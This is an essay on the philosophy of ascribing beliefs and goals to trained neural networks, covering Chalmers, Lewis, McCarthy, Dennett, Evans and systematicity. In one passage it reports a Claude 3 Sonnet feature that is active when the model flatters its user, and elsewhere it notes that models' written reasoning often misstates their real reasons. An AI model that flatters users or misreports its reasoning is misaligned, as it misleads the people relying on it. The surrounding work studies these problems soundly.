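# Constraints on ascribing beliefs and goals to learned AI systems

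## What it means to ascribe a belief or a goal to a machine

Beliefs and goals are the standard examples of what philosophers call propositional attitudes, which are stances toward a claim about the world, such as holding it true or trying to make it true. An ascription is a statement that a subject has such an attitude. People constantly ascribe attitudes to one another, and some researchers now ascribe them to computer systems whose inner workings nobody wrote by hand. For example, "The network believes that there is a black disc on e4" ascribes a belief to an artificial neural network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from records of games.

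The sentence names a system (the network), an attitude (belief) and a content (that there is a black disc on e4). It does not mention the physical or computational state of the machine that must carry this content whenever the ascription is true. Philosophers call such a state the vehicle of the content. In a neural network the vehicle would be a pattern of numbers, which does not resemble a disc or a square. Something has to connect the pattern to the disc and the square, and much of the dispute over machine beliefs is about what makes that connection.

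### Contents and attitudes

The content of a belief is a proposition, which is true or false and is distinct from any sentence that expresses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of one person who says "La terra si muove" and another who says "the earth moves". They express the same proposition, and if both are sincere, they share a belief. A proposition's truth condition is the way the world must be for the proposition to be true.

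Philosophers model propositions in two standard ways, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) allows for both. On one model, a proposition is a structure built from concepts, roughly as a sentence is built from words. On the other, it is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. For a system that deals only with Othello, a board position can serve as a "world", and the proposition that there is a black disc on e4 is then the set of all positions with a black disc on that square.

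The two models can give different counts of propositions. The sentences "there is a black disc on e4" and "e4 is occupied, and not by a white disc" are true in exactly the same positions, because Othello discs show either black or white. They therefore express one proposition on the set model, but two on the structured model, because only the second sentence contains the concepts *white* and *not*. The set model makes entailment easy to state, since one proposition entails another when every world in the first also belongs to the second. But a bare set of worlds has no concepts as parts, so only the structured model provides parts that can recombine. The set model also covers states that are not much like sentences. Chalmers mentions a mouse's map-like representation of places, which can be accurate or inaccurate even though it isn't naturally written as subject and predicate.

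An attitude is the way a system holds a content. Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so it has a truth condition and is mistaken if it does not match. A desire or goal has a satisfaction condition, which is how the world must be for the goal to be met, and a goal is not mistaken just because it is unmet. The same proposition can be the content of different attitudes. For example, a player may believe that there is a black disc on e4, want there to be one, or merely suppose that there is one to work out what would follow. Some attitudes come in degrees. Credence is degree of belief, so a credence of 0.25 in rain today is a subjective probability of one in four. Utility is the corresponding notion for desire, though it lacks an obvious absolute scale and perhaps amounts to preferring some outcomes to others.

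What an observer should expect a machine to do depends on these distinctions. Chalmers points out that if researchers find the concepts *kill* and *humans* both active in a system, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A list of active concepts leaves out how they combine. Even an observer who knows which proposition the system represents still needs to know whether it is a belief or a goal. For example, a lending system might represent that members of some group are often refused loans, which could be accurate sociology as a belief but would be discrimination as a goal.

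A sparse auto-encoder is a network trained to represent another network's activity as a small number of active features from a very large set. Chalmers discusses a 2024 application to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the set held 34 million features and only about a hundred were active at a time. One feature looks like a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, since it responded to text and pictures of the bridge, and the model talked obsessively about the bridge when researchers amplified it. Another feature, for sycophancy, was active when the model flattered its user. Chalmers doubts that this one is a concept at all, because a system can flatter without having any notion of flattery. Even with a perfect list of concepts, activity in the bridge feature would not show whether the model believed the bridge was large, was wondering about it, or was planning a trip there.

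### What is open to view inside a network

An artificial neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. When the network receives an input, such as a passage of text or a list of Othello moves, each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a fixed function and passes on the result, called its activation. Activations change from input to input, while the weights stay fixed after training. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes training as adjusting the weights little by little, over millions or billions of examples, to reduce a measured error. Programmers don't write rules about Othello discs or verbs into the network, so if the trained network follows such a rule, researchers have to discover it afterwards.

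For this they have two main tools. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read some property off the network's activations. Take a language model that must continue the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". To choose between "are" and "is", it helps to register that the subject is plural. Researchers can collect sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the activations that each produces, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about grammatical number. The network might still make no use of it. So researchers turn to an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state made to see what changes downstream. They erase the information about number, leave the rest alone as far as they can, and check whether the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. If they do, the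 network was relying on what the probe had found. (The claim about the Othello network and e4 rests on both kinds of evidence.)

The parts of a network also correspond roughly to an old distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. A dispositional attitude is inactive but ready to become active, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent attitude is active now, such as the judgment a person makes while comparing two countries' medal counts. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights dispositional ones. The ascription about e4 concerns an occurrent state, since the disc may change colour on the next move. A belief about the rules of Othello, if the network has one, would have to be in the weights.

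Such a network is only partly understood. Anyone with access to the files can read every weight and activation, alter any of them, and run the system again, while brain anatomists can do nothing comparable. Yet there is no accepted theory of what most of these numbers stand for. In the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, just under half of the auto-encoder's features seemed interpretable, and Chalmers finds it somewhat questionable that Claude itself did the interpreting. Philosophers have theories of how physical states get their contents. Some appeal to what a state correlates with, others to what the system uses it for, and many now combine the two, but Chalmers grants that nothing close to a complete theory exists.

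### Radical interpretation

The problem of working out beliefs and goals from a complete physical description is older than the networks. *Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) posed it for an imaginary man called Karl. We start with all the physical facts about Karl: how he and every part of him moves, what signals reach him, his physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. We know nothing yet of his mind or language. We must work out what he believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. A finished answer would list the propositions Karl believes or desires, with a sentence expressing each one, how strongly he holds the attitude, and when.

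Lewis was not offering advice to investigators. His question was "how do the facts determine these facts?", and the all-knowing interpreter only dramatises it. If the physical facts fix Karl's beliefs at all, something must link the one to the other, and Lewis looked for the link in constraints that any correct interpretation has to meet, more or less. He proposed six:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires roughly what he ought to by our lights, with allowance for his own evidence and training.
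- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reason for what his body does. In the terms of decision theory, what he does has the highest expected utility among his options.
- Truthfulness: he takes part in a practice of speaking truly, so that he wants not to shout his word for "lion" unless a lion is there, and expects the same of others.
- Generativity: the truth conditions of his sentences follow from finitely many rules, preferably simple ones.
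- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- The triangle principle: his attitudes come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Four of Lewis's six constraints concern the language of the person being interpreted. A network that only predicts Othello moves has no language to interpret, so an interpreter would have to rely almost entirely on the other two, charity and rationalization. Lewis also drew his constraints from the common-sense theory of persons, and insisted that they contain nothing beyond it, because anything more would change the subject. They may therefore not fit a trained network, which is not a person and whose psychology, if it has one, may be unlike ours. Chalmers thinks at least one principle still applies, because it is plausibly part of what belief and desire are. By this principle, a system that desires something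 will tend to do what it believes will bring that thing about.

Lewis later decided that he had stated the problem too individualistically. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) corrects this with the example of a mass-produced pocket calculator. A certain hardware state counts as having a particular number stored in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that type. If a factory defect makes the state play a different role in one calculator, Lewis still says that the number is in the register, because what matters is the scheme that best fits the kind as a whole. It is far from obvious what the kind would be for a learned system. It might include every run of the same weights, or every network that the same training procedure could have produced, and a state could get different contents depending on which is chosen.

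Donald Davidson, who named radical interpretation the year before Lewis's paper, allowed the interpreter much less information. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson's interpreter observes what the speaker says and when, and may also assume that the speaker holds certain sentences true. Chalmers's description of this interpreter as restricted to behaviour is therefore nearly right, but it leaves out that assumption. The interpreter may not start with detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions, according to the abstract of Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). Suppose a speaker holds "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining nearby. She does so partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what she believes about the weather, so the interpreter has to work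 out both from one observation. Following the principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that she sensibly believes it is raining, and infers the meaning from that.

Lewis regarded this as part of his own problem, and suspected that it was severely indeterminate when taken alone. He preferred the reverse order, in which the interpreter works out the subject's attitudes from all kinds of behaviour and the subject's history of evidence before interpreting the language.

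The difference between the two starting points matters a good deal for machines. Millière and Buckner recall a device that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each remark in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Suppose a second machine produces identical replies by working them out. An interpreter who sees only outward behaviour has the same evidence about both machines, and so no reason to treat them differently. Lewis's interpreter also knows their inner workings, and may treat them differently if any of the constraints applies to those workings. Millière and Buckner also report a view that doesn't require this knowledge. It holds that coherent, goal-directed conversation justifies ascribing attitudes to a language model, provided that doing so best explains the conversation.

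### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes that Lewis's problem, which Lewis said was not a real-life task, has become something like one for artificial networks. He calls the programme propositional interpretability, which means explaining what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. The interpreter starts from computational facts rather than the physical facts Lewis used for Karl. These include the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and the interpreter also uses relevant facts about its environment. Access to these facts is nearly but not perfectly complete, since even full knowledge of a program does not always tell us whether it will halt.

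The concrete aim is a thought log, in which a second system records the first system's attitudes as they arise. Chalmers's sample log for a chess-playing machine has four entries: the goal of winning the game; the judgment, held with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win; the goal of making that move; and the move itself. Each entry gives both an attitude and a proposition, and the order of the entries briefly explains why the queen moved. Two of Chalmers's extensions would add to that explanation. Reason logging would mark which earlier attitudes supported which later ones, and mechanism logging would identify the internal machinery responsible.

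A log of a system's attitudes cannot be complete if attitudes are as numerous as they seem. A system that believes some proposition *p* arguably also has the dispositional belief that *p or q* for every proposition *q*, and there are infinitely many such propositions. Chalmers would therefore log only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or let users search for what they want to know.

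Present methods fall well short even of this. A standard probe must be trained separately for each proposition, on cases where the researchers already know whether it is true, so it will not find a belief that nobody thought to look for. Probes also detect states that resemble beliefs, and there is no obvious way to extend them to goals, which someone worried about a dangerous system would most want to see. A model's written chain of reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often inaccurate about the reasons for the model's answer. Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

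He also wants it to go ahead without first settling whether machines have minds, so he introduces generalized propositional attitudes, which need not be mental states. In this usage, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. This sensibly avoids a long argument about consciousness, but it also makes the standard very low. If a thermostat meets it, showing that a network does too tells us little about the network, and a log could fill up with entries that no discovery about the machine would lead anyone to remove.

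So we need to restrict the entries, and there are two old proposals for how. The first, systematicity, requires that a system able to have some contents also be able to have the contents made by recombining their parts. The second, implication, requires that the contents we assign stand, at least approximately, in the logical relations that hold among propositions, so that a network that believes e4 is black does not also believe e4 is empty. How many rival assignments do these requirements rule out? Are they enough, together with what researchers can read and alter inside a trained network, to make the claim "the network believes that there is a black disc on e4" falsifiable?

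## Why truth conditions are cheap

Chalmers's thermostat, which represents the temperature and has a goal for it, invites a sceptical argument about machine beliefs in general. The argument has three premises:

1. To ascribe truth conditions to a system's states, we need only a mapping from those states to conditions in the world under which the system's responses are appropriate.
2. Nearly every system admits such a mapping.
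3. What holds of nearly everything tells us little about any one thing.

If all three are true, we learn little about a network from hearing that it has states with truth conditions. A particular mapping may still be informative. Someone who hears that a thermostat's closed switch "means" that the room is below 20 degrees learns how this thermostat differs from one set to 25. But she would learn just as much from hearing that the switch closes below 20, without any mention of meaning.

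People who call such ascriptions "cheap" may mean different things. One complaint is that for any system, some assignment of truth conditions exists. Another is that many rival assignments fit the same system equally well. A third is that even an assignment that fits and has no rivals explains nothing more than a plainer description does. The premises above state only the first complaint, and answering it may not answer the others. If some rule established that chess computers have contents and thermostats don't, we would still have to find out which contents a chess computer has.

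### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy defended ascribing beliefs and goals to simple machines, partly as a provocation. His example in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heat is on.

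The philosopher John Searle made fun of this. In a 1983 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and getting the same three in reply. McCarthy was claiming rather little, though the ascription sounds extravagant. He calls an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to thermostats but conceded that we understand thermostats well enough without doing so.

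McCarthy proposed criteria for judging a complete table of which sentences a machine believes in each of its states, rather than defining each belief separately. The beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another, be as consistent as possible, and change sensibly over time and with observation. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If it makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we also ascribe a goal that involves lying. When two tables account for the behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs. A table that fits a family of machines is better than one that fits a single machine.

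The thermostat does well by these criteria, but mostly because there is little to judge. It holds one belief at a time, so it can't contradict itself, and it does no reasoning that could go wrong. McCarthy also saw no need to say that it understands the concept *too cold*. The structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat.

Even the thermostat allows more than one table. In McCarthy's second table, it has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He finds it unclear which table is better, though the second is more convenient for discussing errors in the thermometer. He expects this ambiguity to disappear for more interesting systems, and he compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. A solver who finds a cipher that yields a plausible message cannot prove that no other cipher would, but people almost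 never find two solutions unless the text is very short.

The comparison is good, but it also helps the sceptic. A thermostat is like a very short cryptogram, which can have several solutions. Even a long cryptogram has a single solution only because the solver insists on a plausible message. If any string of letters would do, any cipher would solve it. The argument therefore depends on whether the criteria for beliefs are as demanding as the solver's criteria for a message, and McCarthy admits that his criteria for beliefs are vague. His other reason for optimism is that if radically different ascriptions were equally good, we would notice ambiguities in our acquaintances' beliefs that we could not resolve. But our acquaintances have bodies, senses and a language like ours. Perhaps we agree about their beliefs because we assume that they resemble us, and we can assume much less about a trained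 network.

McCarthy would also resist the premise that nearly every system qualifies. His preference for fewer beliefs leaves none for a stone that never changes or acts, and he remarks that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, which are more complex than thermostats. A determined interpreter could still manage the car. Its throttle opens when the driver presses the pedal, so we might say that the car wants to please the driver and believes, whenever the throttle is open, that the driver wants to go faster. Nothing in the first premise forbids this. What is wrong with it is that nobody would understand or repair the car any better for having said it. (Hilary Putnam argued for something stronger, that any object runs any program, but his claim is about computation and needs a separate answer.)

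McCarthy's examples of useful ascriptions come from repair. When it was too hot upstairs in his house one day, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. In another example, a shared computer refuses to run a user's program, perhaps because it believes that he has just had his turn or has used up his quota. An engineer can often test these hypotheses while understanding surprisingly little about how the system works inside.

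The shared computer is an easy case because people wrote its program. It presumably stores a number for the user's quota, and its belief about the quota is false when that number is wrong. One of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program is that they are likely to be close to the structure its designer had in mind. This reason doesn't apply to a trained network, because nobody had such a structure in mind. Some of his other reasons still apply. Even with the complete listing of a program, simulating it may be far too slow, and no finite number of simulations will give us a general statement about what it does.

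### What a state carries

In the 1980s some computer scientists assigned contents to machines without mentioning the machines' responses. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted two conceptions of a machine's knowledge. On the usual one, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence that expresses the fact, or stores other sentences from which that sentence follows by logical rules. On the alternative, which he called the situated-automata approach, a machine's knowledge depends on how its state relates to its environment's state over time, and it need not store any sentences.

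In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) give the precise definition. A global state fully describes a situation by giving the state of the environment and the local state of each component of the system. In a given global state, a component knows *p*, meaning that its local state carries *p*, if and only if *p* is true in all the system's global states in which the component has that same local state.

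Take a thermostat whose switch closes below 20 degrees. To find out what the closed switch carries, we look for what all the possible situations in which it is closed have in common. If the thermostat always works, the room is below 20 degrees in every one of them, so the closed switch carries that the room is below 20. It also carries that the room is below 25, because a state carries everything implied by what it carries. It does not carry that the room is below 15, because the switch is also closed at 18.

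The information that a closed thermostat switch carries depends heavily on which situations we count as possible. Suppose that in one house the temperature never falls below 20 unless somebody has left a window open. In that house, the closed switch carries the information that the room is below 20 and also that a window is open. Now suppose we allow for a child who holds an ice cube against the sensor. The switch could then be closed while the room is at 22, so it no longer carries the information that the room is below 20, but at most that the sensor is. If we also allow for contacts that have welded shut, the closed switch carries no information about temperature.

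So a state can never carry false information. If the switch can be closed while the room is warm, then by definition its being closed did not carry the information that the room was cold. Fagin and colleagues note that knowledge in this sense satisfies the axioms of S5, a standard logic of knowledge in which one knows only truths and always knows that one knows them. The thermostat therefore knows that it knows the room is cold, whereas McCarthy denied that it had any beliefs about its beliefs. A more serious difference is that beliefs can be mistaken, so the definition may capture what it is for a state to carry information, but not what it is for a state to be a belief.

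Contents of this kind are also everywhere. A frozen puddle carries the information that the temperature has recently been below zero. *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Probable Epistemic Properties* applies the definition to the insides of a digital machine, beginning with single logic gates and delays, and models each component as an agent. This is legitimate because the definition is a tool for designers. Fagin and colleagues stress that this notion of knowledge is external, meaning that the system's designer uses it to reason about the system and the component cannot answer questions based on what it knows.

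So contents of this kind are very easy to find, but once we have fixed which situations are possible, a state has no rival contents, because the strongest proposition it carries is just the set of those situations in which it occurs. The only choice is which situations to count as possible. The designer of a machine can specify them, and Fagin and colleagues show that the designer's assumptions, such as whether components can forget and whether the environment affects how the system changes, can affect which states of knowledge are attainable. Nobody has drawn up such a specification for a trained network. A pattern of activations may carry the proposition that there is a black disc on e4 if the possible situations are the games made up of legal Othello moves, but nothing so simple if they include arbitrary strings of moves.

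### How beliefs and desires trade off

The sceptic's argument is about when a system's responses are appropriate, which depends on what the system wants. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella when she leaves the house. She may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or she may believe that umbrellas attract water and want to get wet. Either pair of attitudes gives her a reason to take the umbrella.

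Decision theory shows exactly how the two pairs come to the same thing. Her expected gain from taking the umbrella, compared with leaving it at home, is

(chance of staying dry with it − chance of staying dry without it) × (value of being dry − value of being wet).

The left-hand bracket contains only her beliefs and the right-hand bracket only her desires. She takes the umbrella whenever their product is positive. If she gives herself a 0.9 chance of staying dry with the umbrella and a 0.3 chance without it, and values being dry 10 units more than being wet, her expected gain from taking it is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she instead expects a 0.3 chance of staying dry with the umbrella and a 0.9 chance without it, and values being wet 10 units more than being dry, her expected gain is −0.6 × −10, which is also 6. Halving the difference between the chances and doubling the difference between the values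 also leaves the product at 6. Theorems about inferring rewards from behaviour extend this point to whole sequences of choices.

Her choices alone do not count heavily against the perverse interpretation, however long we watch her. If she also buys a raincoat and shelters under awnings, an interpreter can add that she believes raincoats soak people and awnings leak. The interpreter can always do this, adding another false belief each time. But these beliefs fit badly with her evidence, since she has been out with an umbrella before and must have noticed how wet she got. They therefore count heavily against the perverse interpretation under Lewis's principle of charity, which says to interpret people as believing roughly what they should given their evidence.

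The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) accepts in *Intentional Systems* that ascriptions of belief and desire are circular, because each depends on the other. He argues that they can be anchored only by a creature's demonstrable needs for survival, the regularities of its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go, because we assume that mice want to eat and avoid danger. We did not get this assumption from watching one mouse turn right. A trained network has no obvious needs for survival, and natural selection did not design it. Its training might provide a similar anchor if we could tell which goals that training favoured.

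Some rival interpretations don't reverse anything. We can predict that the woman will take the umbrella if she wants some result and believes that taking the umbrella will bring it about. The result must be the same in the belief and the desire, but any result gives the same prediction. If she wants to hide from seagulls and believes that umbrellas hide people from them, she will also take the umbrella. *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, which defends the view that contents come from histories of selection, argues more generally that a psychology that predicts behaviour from internal causes can use contents merely to label causal roles, and that any similar structure could supply the labels if it still linked the internal states to the right behaviour.

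Success semantics, a well-known proposal about truth conditions, makes their dependence on desires explicit. It holds that the truth condition of a belief is whatever condition would make the actions based on it succeed, where an action succeeds if it satisfies the desires behind it. Suppose the woman wants to stay dry and also wants not to carry an umbrella for nothing. Taking the umbrella satisfies both desires only if it rains, so her belief is true if and only if it rains. If we leave out her desire not to carry it for nothing, taking the umbrella also succeeds on dry days, and the belief is true whatever the weather. If instead she wants to get wet, the belief is true only if carrying an umbrella gets her wet. Success semantics therefore assigns her belief a definite truth condition only once we have specified what she wants.

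The truth condition of the thermostat's closed switch also depends on which goal we ascribe to the thermostat. If its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, closing the switch succeeds when the room is colder than that, so the closed switch is true when the room is below 20 degrees. If its goal is to burn fuel, closing the switch succeeds whenever there is fuel in the tank, so the closed switch is true when the tank contains fuel.

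*The Teleological Theory of Representation* therefore begins with desires. A desire's satisfaction condition is the effect for which past selection favoured that desire. A belief's truth condition is then the condition under which the actions it prompts will satisfy the desires. Selection can occur through an individual's learning as well as through evolution, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar to get food. The appeal to selection breaks the circle because it adds facts about the system's history that we cannot infer from its present behaviour.

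False beliefs can be useful, so we can't leave out desires and say that a belief is true in whatever circumstances it is useful to have. Evolution may have disposed people to believe, as a fight becomes unavoidable, that they will not be hurt, because those who believe it do not flinch. If usefulness were enough for truth, that belief would be true of many people who are about to be injured. The chapter's example is Cuthbert Coward, who would rather stay unhurt than win. Believing that he is safe may get him into battle, with whatever biological benefits that brings, but his own desire is satisfied only if he comes out unhurt. So "appropriate" in the sceptic's first premise should mean appropriate to the system's desires, and an interpreter with no independent way to find out those desires can choose ones that fit the truth conditions they want to assign.

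### The intentional stance

Dennett answers the complaint that the ascriptions explain nothing. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances, that an opponent could use to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. An opponent who takes the physical stance traces energy through the circuits. One who takes the design stance works through the program and assumes that it will run without a fault. One who takes the intentional stance ignores both, ascribes goals and information to the machine, and predicts that it will make the most rational move. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational player. We should expect the intentional stance to be useful when we have reason to think a system is well designed and doubt that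 we can predict it in practice from the other two stances.

By this test, ascribing beliefs to the thermostat adds nothing. "The switch closes below 20 degrees" gives us all the predictions that "it believes the room is too cold" does, and is just as easy to use. Ascribing goals and information to the chess computer passes the test, because it lets us predict moves that nobody could have worked out from the wiring. McCarthy could agree about both machines, since he had already said that we don't need beliefs to understand thermostats.

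Dennett openly accepts that, under this test, whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how a particular observer sets about predicting it. But researchers who have a network's weights can predict its next output by running a copy, and no ascription of beliefs will be more accurate than that. To be worth making, an ascription has to offer something the copy doesn't. McCarthy's point about simulations suggests that it could summarize in a sentence how the network will respond to a thousand positions that nobody has tried.

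Predictive success does not settle which of two rival interpretations is correct either. We normally say that the chess computer wants to win and believes that certain moves lead to victory. We would predict the same moves if we said that it wants to lose and believes that those moves lead to defeat. The second interpretation is more awkward, because we would find the moves by working out the first and then reversing it, and it implies that the machine is deeply mistaken about chess. These are reasons of economy and charity, but the moves support both interpretations equally. Dennett thinks doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs are misplaced, since we make the same calculation whether we call what we ascribe beliefs or "belief-analogues". On this view, it is hard to see what the real difference between the two interpretations could be.

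Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, thinks much of this is close to true but objects to its idealised rationality and its instrumentalism, the view that beliefs and desires are fictions we use to calculate what a system will do. Dennett's interpreter ascribes the beliefs a system ought to have, given its senses, needs and history. When a prediction fails, she revises what she thinks the system knows or wants before she questions its rationality. This is an unpromising way to study a trained network, which may have learned mistakes from its data that no rational believer would make. The interpreter can accommodate each mistake after seeing it, but has no reason to expect it beforehand.

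The instrumentalism is clearest in an example of Dennett's that Stich discusses. A robot, Ruth, has internal processes that closely model those of a person, Mary. Another robot, Sally, gives the same outputs as Ruth for the same inputs but computes them quite differently, and her delays and errors may not match Mary's. According to Dennett, Mary's beliefs and desires predict Sally's actions as well as they predict Ruth's, so we can ascribe them equally to both. Ascribing them assumes nothing about the robots' internal workings except that they can produce this kind of behaviour. Dennett allows that some systems might have an internal state for each belief, but he thinks this is unlikely even for people.

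If Dennett is right, researchers cannot show that a network lacks a belief by examining its internals, so long as ascribing the belief predicts its behaviour. A probe that failed to find a representation of the disc on e4 would not be evidence against the belief. Researchers who want such findings to count must go beyond Dennett and claim that something inside the network corresponds to the belief. That claim is riskier because it could be false even of a network whose behaviour we predict very well by ascribing beliefs to it.

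In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a practical reason to take the risk. Suppose that ascribing a goal to a system has successfully predicted its behaviour in every situation so far. Shah asks why this should keep working in new kinds of situation, which are the ones that worry him because he has in mind AI systems that might cause human extinction. Past success alone gives no reason to expect that it will. jbkjr replies that we can require an ascription to hold up in new situations too, but agrees that finding one that does will take further assumptions about how the system works. The Othello network raises the same question on a small scale. Suppose its moves in ordinary games are just what we would expect if it believed that e4 was black. The same belief may or may not predict its moves in a bizarre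 position that no sensible players would reach, depending on whether the network has a state for e4 that can combine with its states for the other squares or has only stored responses to positions like those it has seen.

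## Systematicity, or contents that recombine

Anyone who can think that Alice is tall and that Bob is rich can also think that Alice is rich, even if they have no evidence that she is or are sure that she isn't. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans called this the Generality Constraint and made it a condition on having thoughts at all. In general form, whoever can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, whether or not they believe either.

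Evans's reason was that a person needs two abilities to think that Alice is tall, the ability to think of Alice and the ability to think of something as tall. Someone might be able to think that Alice is tall, but be unable to think anything else about Alice or to think of anyone else as tall. She would have only one ability, and we would have no good reason to describe it by mentioning Alice and tallness separately. Evans allowed any state or process, not only a symbol in the head, to underlie the ability to think of Alice, so long as the same ability was at work in all of a thinker's thoughts about Alice.

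In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar-sounding claim for a different purpose. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Everyone who understands this sentence also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn took this as a fact about people and tried to explain it. They argued that the mind stores thoughts as structures of symbols, with separate parts for Ann, Bill, Claire and introducing, so a mind with the parts for one thought has the parts for the other. They also argued that neural networks don't explain this fact, because they need not contain such parts.

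A creature that understood only one of the two sentences would be a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn's generalisation about minds. For Evans, such a creature would not have a thought about Ann, Bill and Claire at all. An interpreter of a trained network needs Evans's condition to decide which contents to ascribe. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation suggests what to look for inside the network.

### What recombination rules out

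Suppose a system reads sentences such as "Alice lives in Laos", each placing Alice, Bob, Carol or Dave in Laos, Peru, Italy or Japan. It enters a different internal state after each of the sixteen possible sentences, and we want to know which proposition each state carries. If any one-to-one assignment of propositions to states is allowed, there are 16!, or about 2.1 × 10¹³, possible assignments. Most of them give the four states that follow sentences about Alice propositions about more than one person.

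The number of possible assignments falls steeply if the contents must be built from parts. Suppose each state has one component that depends only on the person and another that depends only on the country. We can match the four person-components to the four people in 4! = 24 ways, and likewise for the countries. That leaves 24 × 24 = 576 assignments, about one 36-billionth of the original number. (There would be 576 more if the components that vary with the person could stand for countries and vice versa.) With ten people and ten countries, there are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ unrestricted assignments but only about 1.3 × 10¹³ built from parts, which is fewer than the unrestricted assignments for the original sixteen sentences.

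The 576 survivors are relabellings. We might exchange Alice and Bob throughout, for example, and every recombination would work as before. To remove these we have to tie some of the parts to the world. If we know what three of the person-components and three of the country-components stand for, we can find the fourth of each by elimination, and a single assignment remains. Three sentences would be enough for this, since "Alice lives in Laos", "Bob lives in Peru" and "Carol lives in Italy" mention three people and three countries between them. Without parts we would have to settle fifteen of the sixteen states one at a time. (What makes a component stand for Alice in the first place is a separate question, about reference.)

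However, the Generality Constraint rules out none of the 2.1 × 10¹³ assignments if we read it only as a requirement on which contents a system can have. Each assignment gives the system all sixteen propositions, so each already includes everything the system could get by recombining. The reduction came from the further assumption that the four Alice states have something in common that the other twelve lack. This assumption is close to Evans's own reason for the constraint, but it is a claim about how the system works, and a list of what the system can represent is not enough to support it.

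### A table that gives all the right answers

Suppose a machine stores a table with sixteen rows. Each row contains one of our sentences and the right answer to every question anyone will ask about it. The machine finds the row that matches its input and prints the answers. It never makes a mistake, and it handles "Alice lives in Peru" exactly as well as "Alice lives in Laos".

Goodale and Mascarenhas discuss an even smaller case, a community of minds whose language has exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. The most efficient way to build such a mind is probably to list the four sentences. But if every mind in the community has all four, a list doesn't explain why none has only three. We can see the pattern only by analysing the sentences into two names and a relation. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that systematicity, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, is about explaining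 a system's abilities, and that good behaviour alone cannot establish it.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes Evans's test for whether a speaker understands sentences by combining the meanings of their words. In a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, a speaker could understand all hundred sentences by knowing a hundred separate facts, one about the meaning of each sentence, or by knowing twenty facts about the meanings of the words and combining them. The philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Crispin Wright doubted that any evidence could distinguish these two kinds of speaker. Evans proposed teaching the speaker a new name in a single sentence, *Fz*, and checking whether she then understands *Gz* and *Hz*. Only a speaker who combines word meanings will.

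Our table fails this test. If somebody adds a row for "Erin lives in Laos", the machine still cannot answer questions about "Erin lives in Peru" until it gets another row. The table also fails a second test, which requires access to the machine's insides. If a machine had a single component for Alice, we could change its answers to all four sentences about her by altering that component, but in the table we would have to alter four rows. So the table has a complete range of responses, but we have no basis for saying that any part of it represents Alice.

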